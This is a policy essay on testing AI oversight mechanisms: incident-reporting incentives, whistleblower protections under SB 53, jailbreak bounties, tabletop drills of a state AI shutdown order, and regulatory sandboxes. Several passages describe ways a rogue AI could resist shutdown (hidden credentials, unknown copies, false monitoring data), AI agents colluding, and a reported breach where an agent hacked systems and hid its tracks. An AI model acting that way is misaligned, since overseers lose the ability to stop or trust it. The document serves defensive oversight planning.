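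If a report costs a company $200 and a missed incident brings a $1 million fine, the company should report anything with more than a one in 5,000 chance of bringing that fine. Raising the fines in AI laws enough to deter concealment may therefore also encourage companies to report trivia. A regulator could reduce this problem by fining companies for hiding incidents they recognised as serious, but not for honest misjudgements.

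### Whether an insider could use the channel

Employees know about problems that no outsider could find, but an employee with concerns needs to know who is covered, what they may report and who will respond. A tester can check how a law answers these questions by inventing insiders and working out how the law would apply to each. The table applies the questions to California's SB 53, following LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* and, for outside evaluators, Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

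| Insider | What they want to report | Protected from retaliation? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | A model could help someone build a biological weapon, but the company has broken no law | Yes, with reasonable cause to believe the danger is real and large enough |
| Safety researcher | A lawful risk that might kill 40 people | No, because the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage |
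| Sales engineer | The same weapon risk | Probably not |
| Sales engineer | The company hid an incident it had to report | Yes, under the state's general law |
| Contractor who tests models | Either of these | Probably not, unless a court treats them as an employee |
| Outside evaluator | The developer ignored a dangerous finding | No, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it |

The law is unclear about which jobs count as safety roles. LawAI thinks the definition might include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. A tester could give these cases to 20 employees from different teams and ask each what they would do. If most can't tell whether the law protects them, many will probably keep quiet.

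The San Francisco Public Press criticised the changes made to SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before the legislature passed it. Earlier drafts had covered contractors, board members and all employees. It contrasted the final version with aviation, car and railway laws, which protect any worker who reports a safety hazard. It also concluded that SB 53 protects whistleblowers only after harm has happened. LawAI's contrary reading is more convincing, because the clause it quotes covers a "specific and substantial danger" that has not yet hurt anyone.

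Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that wider protection would let more people use it unfairly against companies, and that companies also worried about their trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the law "a very bold new step" because it protects reports about practices that break no law. Wiener has a point when SB 53 is compared with California's general whistleblower law, which covers only violations. Gandhi's argument is weaker, because SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or people inside the company, and doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure. Contractors could have the same right without being able to take secrets to a newspaper.

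The penalty for retaliating is also small, at up to $10,000 per violation, although a whistleblower can sue for damages.

It is less clear who would act on a whistleblower's report. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The law doesn't require the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential. In a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act. People who answer such a survey may be unusually worried, but they are also the most likely to use the channel. Ganz and Koch add that the Attorney General's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert.

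With the Attorney General's permission, a former employee of an AI company could call the office's whistleblower hotline with an invented case. The test would show whether the person who answers asks sensible questions, whether anyone with technical knowledge calls back, and how many people learn the caller's name.

Europe's AI Office opened its own whistleblower channel in November 2025. People can write anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the Office through an encrypted inbox. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the directive also protects relatives who might suffer retaliation. An employee in San Francisco could use the channel, but European law probably wouldn't stop their employer from firing them.

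Federal protection in the United States is still a proposal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would cover contractors as well as employees but offers no reward. Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it took too long, go to court.

### What a reward would have to pay

The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers since 2012. If someone's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. By September 2024, the Commission had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people.

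Those awards show that insiders will report information good enough to support a case, though some of the frauds might have come to light anyway. The programme also gets flooded with tips. In the 2024 financial year, two people sent more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips the Commission received. The Commission can bar people who repeatedly make frivolous award claims, which deters some abuse without requiring a deposit.

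Copying the formula into California's AI law would achieve very little. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so the fine for a single violation could never exceed the Commission's threshold. Three violations fined a total of $3 million would produce an award of $300,000 to $900,000. An employee with a 30% chance of losing $2 million in pay and shares would face an expected loss of $600,000, and the expected award would be smaller than that range suggests because the case might not succeed.

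AI company employees who speak out risk losing their shares. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate committee that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. SB 53 has no clause on such clawbacks, according to the San Francisco Public Press. A state that wanted to pay AI whistleblowers would therefore need much larger fines or a separate fund, perhaps financed by a levy on developers and similar to the common pool that paid auditors in Gujarat.

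### What AI developers pay for

AI developers run bounties, mostly for narrow technical failures. In 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak that defeated the filters meant to stop its models from helping with weapons. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that made its ChatGPT agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Applicants needed OpenAI's approval and had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, paid for security flaws but not for jailbreaks or other problems with what a model writes.

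These schemes can reveal weaknesses, and a fixed set of questions makes it easy to judge whether somebody has won. But none paid for evidence that a developer had hidden an incident, broken its own safety framework or lost control of a model it used internally. The people who would know are mostly employees, and bounties normally exclude them.

For each event that the overseer wants to catch, a tester can check whether a bounty would pay someone to report it. Across California's four categories of critical safety incident, bounties cover some of the ways that model weights could be stolen and some of the ways that a model could help with weapons, but hardly any of the rest. The tester should also ask who receives a successful report. If it goes only to the developer, under a confidentiality agreement, the regulator may never learn of the flaw.

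### Trying the rules on volunteers

Before anyone relies on a set of incentives, economists can test it by paying volunteers to play under its rules. The experimenter gives each volunteer a private cost or value and lets them keep their profit in real money. Because the experimenter chose those numbers, they can easily spot any dishonest offer. Different groups play under different rules, so the experimenter can compare the results.

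The best-known example of a rule failing this test comes from the yearly auction of permits to emit sulphur dioxide that the US Environmental Protection Agency held from 1993. The rules matched the seller with the lowest asking price to the buyer with the highest bid, and the seller was paid the full bid, so the seller who asked for the least received the highest price.

Suppose two buyers bid $200 and $150 for permits. One seller needs at least $90 for a permit and another needs at least $120. If both ask for what they need, the first receives $200 and the second $150. But if the second asks for $80, that seller moves ahead of the first and receives the $200. The first then has a reason to ask for even less, and each seller keeps having a reason to undercut the other.

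In *EPA's New Emissions Trading Mechanism*, Timothy Cason and Charles Plott (1996) had volunteers trade permits under the EPA's auction rules and under an ordinary auction with one price for everyone. Under the EPA's rules, sellers understated the lowest price they would accept, and buyers bid less than the permits were worth to them. In the single-price auction, prices were a better guide to the permits' value and more of the worthwhile trades took place, because a seller could rarely raise the price by asking for less.

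The experiment came too late to prevent the mistake, since the real auctions had already begun. The mistake also did less damage than the results might suggest, because power companies soon traded most permits privately. So the experiment showed how the rules influenced people's behavior, but not how much that would matter in the actual market.

A tester could try the deposit in the same way. Volunteers would receive a series of claims, each with a stated chance of being true, and decide which to submit. One group would pay no deposit, another a small one and a third a large one. The inequality predicts where each group should stop submitting. If people refuse even good bets because they hate losing a deposit, as many do, the deposit will deter more true reports than the inequality predicts. The experiment would be much less informative about whistleblowers, because it can't reproduce the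 fear of losing a career.

### Language models in place of volunteers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. In *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory* (2025), Shah, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 models bid in more than 1,000 auctions for less than $400 in total. The models behaved much like cautious human bidders in several classic auction types. They were also subject to the "winner's curse", in which the winner is the bidder who most overestimates the prize.

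*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, compared ways of enforcing a rule by having AI models play competing companies that could earn more by colluding. With no rule against it, severe collusion appeared in 50% of runs. A written ban in the models' instructions made no reliable difference. When a separate program watched for signs of collusion and imposed penalties, severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. This is useful evidence about controlling AI agents, but the study had no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that companies run by people would react the same way.

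Even a close match between simulated results and past human results can mislead, because the models were probably trained on descriptions of those experiments. Running one model a thousand times is also more like asking one person a thousand times than asking a thousand people. The model loses nothing when it forfeits a pretend deposit or reports a simulated employer, so its choices are very little evidence of what real employees would do when they could lose their income.

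Models are better suited to searching for ways to abuse a rule, because a working exploit is worth knowing about no matter how unusual the agent that found it. They may also be realistic subjects for testing whether a bounty program would be flooded with reports. Stenberg writes that almost every security report curl receives now involves AI, so a tester who set a hundred AI agents to earn money from a draft bounty would simulate much of the traffic it would really receive.

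Before relying on models in place of people, the tester should try them on a rule whose effect on people is already known. The sulphur auction would work, with the permits disguised as another product and all the numbers changed. If the simulated sellers, unlike human sellers, ask for the lowest price they would really accept, the tester should go back to paying volunteers.

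## Tabletop exercises and live drills

After a bounty hunter or a whistleblower reports a problem to an overseer, officials have to decide what to do, often quickly and alongside people they have never met. They can practise this in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through an invented crisis, or in a live drill, where they carry out part of the response, such as switching off a model.

Few organisations that work on AI seem to have practised enough. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* reports that participants at a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025 thought many organisations had untested response plans. Staff may have forgotten their training, or new AI capabilities may have made it obsolete. Aviation and nuclear safety rules, by contrast, require regular exercises.

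### How to build an exercise

The exercise designer starts with a decision that somebody could get wrong, such as "Should the state order this developer to shut down this model tonight?" A particular person has to answer that question, and a late answer is useless. This works better than aPrompt such as "Respond to a rogue AI", which is so broad that the players can discuss it for hours without committing to anything.

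The players in a tabletop exercise should be the people who would take each step in a real crisis. A chief executive probably can't switch off a model, so the engineer who can should take part. If the crisis begins on a Saturday, the weekend duty officer should play for the state.

Each inject, or new piece of information, should force the players to choose between replies that a sensible person could defend. It's usually better to release an inject when the players reach a certain point than at a fixed time, because a slow team may otherwise hear that the developer has obeyed an order the team hasn't sent yet.

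One team should try to defeat the response, for example by keeping the model running for three hours. Its members might include a security specialist and a lawyer who has worked for AI companies. They get a list of permitted tactics, such as disputing the order's wording or forging a message. A designer who planned every obstacle alone would probably miss some that people with a reason to obstruct would find.

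An umpire decides whether each move works. If an official says "we cut the power", the umpire decides whether the computers stop, so a mistaken belief about backup generators could determine the result of the whole exercise. An umpire who works for the agency may also be lenient. The designer should choose an outsider with technical knowledge, write down the main rules before play, and roll dice at agreed odds when nobody knows what would happen. The umpire should log the reason for each ruling, so that readers can judge whether a finding depends on it.

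A recorder notes when each step starts and ends. These times mean little if players only describe what they would do, so a player who says "I'd call the cloud provider" should have to find the number and call it, while another player answers in a different room. The write-up should list each failure, the evidence for it and who could fix it.

### A half-day test of a shutdown order

California may soon have an AI shutdown power worth rehearsing. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes how Governor Gavin Newsom's September order revived the idea of a "kill switch", which he had vetoed in 2024. Among other measures, the recommendations he published in November would require companies to develop verified shutdown protocols for their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly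 on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). An exercise held while lawmakers are still drafting the bill could change its text.

Suppose a draft contains this invented clause:

> The Director of Emergency Services may order a developer to shut down a model that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer must comply immediately.

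The session has half an hour of briefing, three hours of play and an hour of discussion. The state's players are a duty officer, the Director's deputy, a lawyer from the Attorney General's office and an analyst. The Office of Emergency Services already receives developers' regular summaries of risk from internal use, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* notes, so the analyst should be someone who reads them. The developer's incident manager, its lawyer and the engineer with access to the controls sit in a second room. A cloud provider and a hospital have one player each. The rooms can communicate only by phone and email.

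| Released when | Inject | What the players must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Play begins | Three hospitals report that an AI agent built on the model has changed drug orders, and a patient is in intensive care | Who takes charge for the state |
| An official calls the developer | The developer's monitoring shows nothing unusual | How much evidence an order needs |
| The state decides to act | The Director is on a flight with no phone connection | Who else may sign |
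| The order reaches the company | Its lawyer says a customer runs the agent on an altered copy, which the order doesn't mention | What the order covers and who must receive it |
| The developer says the model is off | The model still answers requests through one cloud provider | How the state confirms compliance |
| Access has stopped everywhere | Forty clinics say they used the model to sort emergency calls and want it back | Who may narrow or lift the order |

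The opposing team also chooses when to send the company a forged email withdrawing the order. The umpire notes whether anyone phones the state to check.

The second inject is likely to cause the longest delay. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when losing control of an AI system should trigger an emergency response. The invented clause sets a loose threshold, "imminent risk", but players may disagree about whether three suspicious drug orders meet it. The silent monitoring is also realistic. In July 2026, people familiar with the Hugging Face breach told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agent's hacking only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

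To confirm a shutdown, the state needs more than the developer's word. Its analyst could send the model requests from ordinary customer accounts in several regions, and ask cloud providers whether the computers that ran it are still busy. A reply from the model would prove that a copy is still running, but the lack of one wouldn't prove a full shutdown, because customers can't reach a copy that the company uses internally.

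The recorder's results might look like this, in minutes:

| Step | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First report until the duty officer has a briefing | 15 | 12 |
| Briefing until the state decides to act | 30 | 45 |
| Decision until somebody signs an order | 10 | 20 |
| Signature until a person who can carry out the order acknowledges it | 10 | 13 |
| Acknowledgement until public access stops | 15 | 20 |
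| End of public access until the state confirms the shutdown | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 110 | 150 |

In this example, a switch that worked instantly would save 20 minutes. Officials would save 25 minutes if they met their own targets for deciding and signing, which might take only a list of deputies and a pre-written order. The times from a single run show which steps to look at first, but they can't predict how long a real shutdown would take. The 150 minutes also don't include the time before anyone noticed the altered drug orders.

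The next run should be harder. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, describe six escalating ways to stop an AI system that its operators no longer control:

- the developer or the business using the system detects the problem;
- they cut its network access and revoke its credentials;
- the developer shuts down the model;
- the data centre's operator shuts down the site;
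- the authorities force network companies to disconnect the site;
- a utility cuts its electricity.

The paper gives a reason why each might fail, and each reason could become an inject. The agent may hold passwords that no human knows about, or copies of it may be running on computers that the developer doesn't control. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. A capable AI system might also cause several failures at once, for example by feeding its operators false monitoring data while it creates new accounts, so the opposing team should be free to combine failures.

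Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a system's power quickly, and that the realistic way to force a company that refused to act would be through the courts. They also complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. California's later proposal for verified protocols partly addresses this, but a developer's protocol may not work on a copy that a customer runs, as in the fourth inject. The clause would need to let the state order the customer and the data centre to act as well.

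### What governments, researchers and companies have rehearsed

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, including staff from the FBI, the National Security Agency, OpenAI and Nvidia. They worked out how to share information and coordinate during a simulated cyberattack on an AI system. Participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

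A second exercise later that year tested a draft of that playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI. CISA published the final version in January 2025, shortly after its year-end target. It guides voluntary information sharing and gives the agency no new powers. A California bill proposed a state playbook by July 2026, according to LegiPlex's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

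CISA also published the scenarios, so other agencies can run them again. But CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the exercises' objectives but not how long each step took or which steps failed. The companies quoted in the June announcement offered only praise. Outsiders therefore can't tell what flaws the second exercise exposed in the draft, which would be the best evidence that testing it was worthwhile.

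Neither exercise seems to have tested an order to stop an AI system. RAND has come closer, with a scenario called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs in which players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the president on security. Repeating a scenario helps to separate its effects from the habits of one group of players. The committee's task was to recommend a response, so the runs couldn't show whether a data centre's operator would answer the phone or obey.

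*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through the public and political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that shuts down banking, the internet, or even power and water, and many industry insiders expect a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said it holds "preparedness exercises" and doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

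According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that might follow a disaster. That may be sensible business planning, but it would do little to help California stop a model. A regulator could ask whether the companies have also rehearsed a shutdown, how long it took and who had authority to order it.

Lawson (2026), a critic of how officials and companies talk about cyber threats, argues in *The Day After 2* that such exercises can seem to confirm their own scenarios. A company invents a catastrophe, its executives take it seriously, and reporters then treat the executives' concern as a sign that the catastrophe is likely. Lawson compares this with a 1996 RAND study whose scenario had Iran launch devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. In the actual war with Iran, Lawson writes, cyberattacks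 have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

The criticism is fair when someone cites a scenario as a forecast. The three hospitals in the example above are not evidence of how often AI agents alter drug orders. But if the duty officer doesn't know who can sign an order, that is a real fault even if the imagined attack is implausible. Lawson accepts that planning has value, so the dispute is mostly about what people later claim from an exercise.

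Lawson's list of fictions also includes Eligible Receiver, a 1997 US military exercise that was partly a live test. A National Security Agency team broke into Defense Department computers, exposing actual weaknesses in the department's networks. Other parts of the exercise involved imagined attacks on power grids and depended on what the organisers believed about the grid.

### Whether exercises improve the response

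Two large pandemic exercises took place shortly before Covid-19, so their findings can be compared with what happened. In October 2016, about 950 people from British government bodies, the health service and local agencies took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and resources would not cope, and listed 22 detailed lessons. One concern was whether social care could look after patients whom hospitals needed to discharge.

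By mid-2020, officials had completed only eight of the 22, according to evidence given to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry. The work included a draft pandemic law, which helped ministers pass emergency legislation quickly in March 2020. But preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from other work. Social care was badly exposed in 2020, when hospitals discharged patients to care homes without testing them all for the virus. The government didn't publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, after a newspaper obtained a leaked copy.

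Cygnus also began with flu already widespread, so the players never had to decide whether to stop an outbreak by tracing contacts or closing borders. A smaller British exercise earlier in 2016, called Alice, was based on a coronavirus outbreak and raised questions about quarantine and contact tracing. It had much less influence on national plans, which remained centred on flu.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved 12 states and many federal agencies. In its scenario, a flu virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. The draft report described confusion over which federal agency was in charge, shortages of equipment, and states that didn't know how to request supplies. All three problems appeared again in spring 2020, when the government changed the lead agency in mid-March and states competed for masks and ventilators.

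Both exercises were good at finding weaknesses, but neither led to enough repairs. This is more excusable in the United States, where Covid-19 arrived about five months after Crimson Contagion ended, than in Britain, which had more than three years after its exercise. No agency could have rebuilt the American supply of masks in five months.

South Korea's experience is more encouraging. On 17 December 2019, about two dozen of its disease specialists discussed an imaginary family who had returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. They worked out how to test for a new coronavirus and trace the people it might have infected, and they used that work within weeks. The exercise was small and close to the real event, and the specialists could put its results into practice themselves. It was only part of the reason South Korea was prepared, though, because the country had also changed its laws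 and laboratories after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus.

There is more controlled evidence on the discussion that follows an exercise. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) pooled 46 samples and found that people who reviewed their own performance after a task performed about 25% better on average than those who didn't. This is a good reason to keep the final hour of the example above, even if play overruns. The result doesn't show that an agency will respond better years later, after half the players have changed jobs. A review of health emergency exercises by Elena Skryabina and colleagues (2017) found that much of the evidence came from participants' own reports of what they had learned, but an official may feel better prepared and still not know whom to call.

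### Searching for something hidden

A field trial tests whether inspectors can actually find a hidden copy of a model, whereas players in a tabletop exercise can simply say that they would. The organisation preparing to enforce the global ban on nuclear tests held a large field trial in Jordan in November and December 2014 to see whether inspectors could find signs of a secret underground explosion.

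About 40 inspectors had five weeks to search an area of nearly 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea, using about 150 tonnes of equipment. They flew over the area, listened for small aftershocks, and sampled soil and gas. A separate group had prepared the scenario and its clues without telling the inspectors the answer. Another team played officials of the accused country, who may restrict access to sensitive places under the treaty, so the inspectors had to negotiate as well as search.

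The organisation's head, Lassina Zerbo, said afterwards that the exercise had shown it was "absolutely hopeless" to try to hide a nuclear explosion. One trial at one site can't support such a broad claim. By the same arithmetic as for dummy reports, a single success is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95%. Organisers who want the treaty to succeed may also set a test that inspectors can pass. The trial was much better evidence about practical matters, such as whether the equipment worked in the desert and whether inspectors could handle a difficult host.

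A state could run a small live drill for AI shutdowns. A developer puts copies of a harmless model online under an invented name, one on each of three cloud accounts, and tells the state about only two of them. An official signs a test order, the engineers switch off the two known copies, and the developer reports that it has complied. The state's analysts then have two hours to check the report. The procedure is at fault if they accept the report without checking, but if they search thoroughly and still miss the third copy, they may need better access to cloud providers' records.

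The state should repeat the drill several times, sometimes with no hidden copy, so that analysts can't do well by always accusing the developer. One employee at the developer should know about each hidden copy and be able to stop the drill. No hospital or business should depend on the decoy, which avoids the main danger of practising on a real product. But this makes the drill less realistic, because an official may hesitate much longer before shutting down a model with a million customers.

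Some parts of a shutdown can be tested with even less preparation. An inspector could call each developer's emergency number at three in the morning and time how long it takes to reach someone who can turn off a model. To learn how long a data centre could run without the grid, the state could ask for the records of the centre's last generator test instead of cutting the power.

### Language models as players and umpires

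A half-day exercise takes a dozen people away from their work, so an agency might manage only two a year. Language models could play the same scenario hundreds of times overnight. Exercise designers find this appealing, but there are several evidence-based reasons to be careful.

Language models may choose differently from people. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run imaginary countries. All five sometimes escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in an invented crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions. Both studies used models that are now old. Newer ones may behave differently, but not necessarily more like officials.

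Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that better models will solve the problem. A human player may dislike another player, forget a briefing or protect a private interest, and these quirks affect how real crises unfold. Cohen adds that professional games are mostly meant to examine how people decide, so a machine that reaches a sensible outcome by a different process may be of little use. In the shutdown exercise, for example, a model playing the duty officer would have read and remembered the whole plan, so the exercise would not test what happens when an officer hasn't read the plan or has forgotten it, which is one of the most common ways for a plan to fail.

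Umpires that are language models have other weaknesses. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) looks to human wargaming for ways to improve AI judges.

 

A persuasive player can sway a language model acting as umpire. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested models as referees of a horror role-playing game in which players phrased their requests persuasively. Averaged over all the models, the referees ruled wrongly in 8.4% to 10.4% of cases, depending on the game's setting, and some models did much worse than others. In a shutdown exercise, a company's lawyer would use persuasive phrasing on purpose. If the umpire made 18 rulings on such requests, with an independent 9% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 82%.

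A model may also misinterpret what a player is trying to do. In *CriticaLLM* (2026), nine volunteer experts played role-playing games run by a language model. They liked how the enemies in the game behaved, and most thought the model kept the story coherent. But most said it often missed the intentions behind their actions, and that their choices had little effect. The paper attributes this to a conflict between keeping to the plot and adapting to the players. A model with the same fault, used as an umpire, might disregard an official's unexpected way of stopping the agent, such as freezing the account that pays for its computers, and the exercise would lose its most useful result.

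Designers can still use models to test a scenario before the human players arrive. They could have the models play a draft 200 times and look for injects that nobody needs to answer, or an early move that ends the crisis in ten minutes. A person can check each flaw by reading the transcript, so it hardly matters whether the models played like officials. But the report shouldn't use the share of runs in which the models stopped the agent as an estimate of how well the state would do.

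A model may play the rogue agent better than a person would. Cohen cites the Hugging Face breach as a sign that models respond to difficult tasks by breaking rules and hiding their tracks, which makes them poor stand-ins for a calm official. The same tendency could help a model in the role of rogue agent. It might also try tactics that a human opponent wouldn't think of, and act so fast that officials would have to notice how slow their procedures are. The model should send its moves as text to a human umpire and have no access to real accounts or networks, since the agents in the Hugging Face breach were also supposed to be in a closed test.

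## Regulatory sandboxes as tests of rules

A regulatory sandbox lets officials watch a firm's real product for months under relaxed or closely guided rules, whereas a tabletop exercise lasts half a day and uses an invented crisis. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea of a sandbox to British financial regulation in 2016. *Testbed Europe* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) even calls the EU's whole AI Act "a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning". But most sandboxes test whether a product can comply with a rule, and few could show whether the rule does any good.

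### From application to exit report

Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act set out a fairly typical procedure. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, a firm applies to a national authority, which should answer within three months and normally charges small firms nothing. The Commission adopted more detailed rules on 10 November 2026. Under their preamble, in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), authorities should consider how novel the system is, what legal difficulty it raises and how much officials could learn from it.

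The firm and the authority then agree a plan with objectives, safeguards and a time limit. It can include trials on real users. While the plan runs, officials explain what the Act requires, look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and can stop the testing if a serious risk can't be reduced. For some projects in the public interest, the firm may also reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. The European Commission's *Article 59* allows this only if anonymous or synthetic data won't do, and requires the firm to delete the data afterwards.

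At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and what everyone learned. Whoever later assesses the product must take the report "positively into account", but the firm still has to show that the product complies.

The firm is protected from fines if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. It remains liable for any damage to other people. FARI, a Brussels research institute, points out that the Act does not explicitly let authorities exempt participants from its requirements, so the flexibility comes from the limit on fines. Because the rule stays the same for everyone, it is hard to learn what would happen under a different one.

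### What is running in Europe

Every member state must have at least one AI sandbox, either its own or one shared with other countries. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved it to 2 August 2027. The omnibus also lets the AI Office open a sandbox for the systems it supervises directly.

Spain has made the most progress. Its AI Act sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems and was the only one in operation that August, when five other countries were setting theirs up and 16 had not announced any plans. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on its experience with the sandbox. In Norway, which is outside the EU, the data protection authority has run an AI sandbox for several years and publishes its exit reports, but that sandbox deals mainly with privacy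 law.

Most of the new sandboxes will probably open too late to improve the rules before they take effect. An authority must submit its first annual report a year after its sandbox opens. If the sandbox opens on the last permitted day, the report will be due from 2 August 2028, when the last of the Act's high-risk rules take effect. The rules for uses such as hiring and education will have applied for eight months by then.

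The annual reports are the most useful part for anyone testing the Act, because authorities can use them to recommend revisions to it and must publish at least an abstract. Individual exit reports are much easier to keep private, since the Commission can see one only if the firm agrees, and the public only if both the firm and the authority agree. A firm whose product failed badly has a reason to refuse, so the published exit reports will tend to describe successes.

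Other European sandboxes may go further. On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, under which authorities can grant temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles aren't binding. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) reads the Commission's original proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

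### Programmes that change the rule

Utah's AI office, which opened in 2024, can sign agreements that reduce a firm's fines or give it time to fix a breach before any penalty. An agreement lasts up to a year, and the office can extend it once. The office's early work on mental-health chatbots informed a 2025 state law on them. In January 2026 the state began a trial with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for common long-term medicines. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could act alone. The trial comes close to testing the rule that a human clinician must approve each renewal. But to find out whether the rule is worth keeping, Utah would need to compare the system's errors and delays with those of clinicians who renew the same medicines.

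Utah's Supreme Court had already opened a similar sandbox for legal services in 2020. It lets approved businesses offer these services in ways the court's rules normally forbid, for example under owners who are not lawyers, and requires them to report data on complaints and harm to clients. The court wanted to know whether the bans protect anyone, so its sandbox tests the rules much more directly than Spain's does.

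In October 2025 the British government proposed an "AI Growth Lab", which would temporarily relax particular regulations in fields such as health and transport. Ministers could then make successful changes permanent. The plan would need new legislation. Britain already has narrower schemes. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), its financial regulator, helps firms test AI on real customers, and the medicines regulator uses its "AI Airlock" to look for where the rules on medical devices don't suit AI.

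The American SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would go much further. Under the text in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), a company could ask for a two-year waiver of almost any federal agency's rule and renew it four times, for ten years in all. The agency would have 90 days to decide, with one possible extension of 30 days. If it didn't answer, the White House science office would presume it had no objection. The office could also overrule a refusal on appeal. Participants would have to report harm to consumers within 72 hours.

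Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* describes Cruz's approach as using time-limited trials to decide which rules are necessary. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's text better supports the critics. Its listed purposes are new products, jobs and economic opportunities, and they don't include finding out whether a rule protects people. Applicants don't have to propose any comparison with firms that still follow the rule. If an agency has a backlog, a company could also become exempt from a safety rule without any official there deciding to waive it. Legisletter's *S. 2750* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to a Senate committee on the day Cruz introduced it. The bill will lapse unless it passes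 before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### What the financial sandboxes measured

Finance has the longest record with sandboxes. By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 financial sandboxes in 57 countries. The FCA's was the first. In its first two rounds it received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms went on to run tests. In a 2017 review, the FCA reported that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round went on towards a wider launch, and that at least 40% raised investment during or after their tests. These figures have no comparison group, and the FCA had turned away about two thirds of applicants, so the firms it chose might have done well anyway.

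Giulio Cornelli and colleagues addressed part of this problem in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024) by comparing firms that had entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not entered yet, which they could do because the FCA admitted firms in batches. Entry led firms to raise about 15% more capital and made them about 50% more likely to raise any. Firms in the sandbox also survived longer and filed more patents. Cornelli and colleagues think that entry reassured investors and reduced the cost and uncertainty of regulation. Their comparison is much better evidence than the FCA's own figures, though the FCA may have admitted firms just when they were ready to grow.

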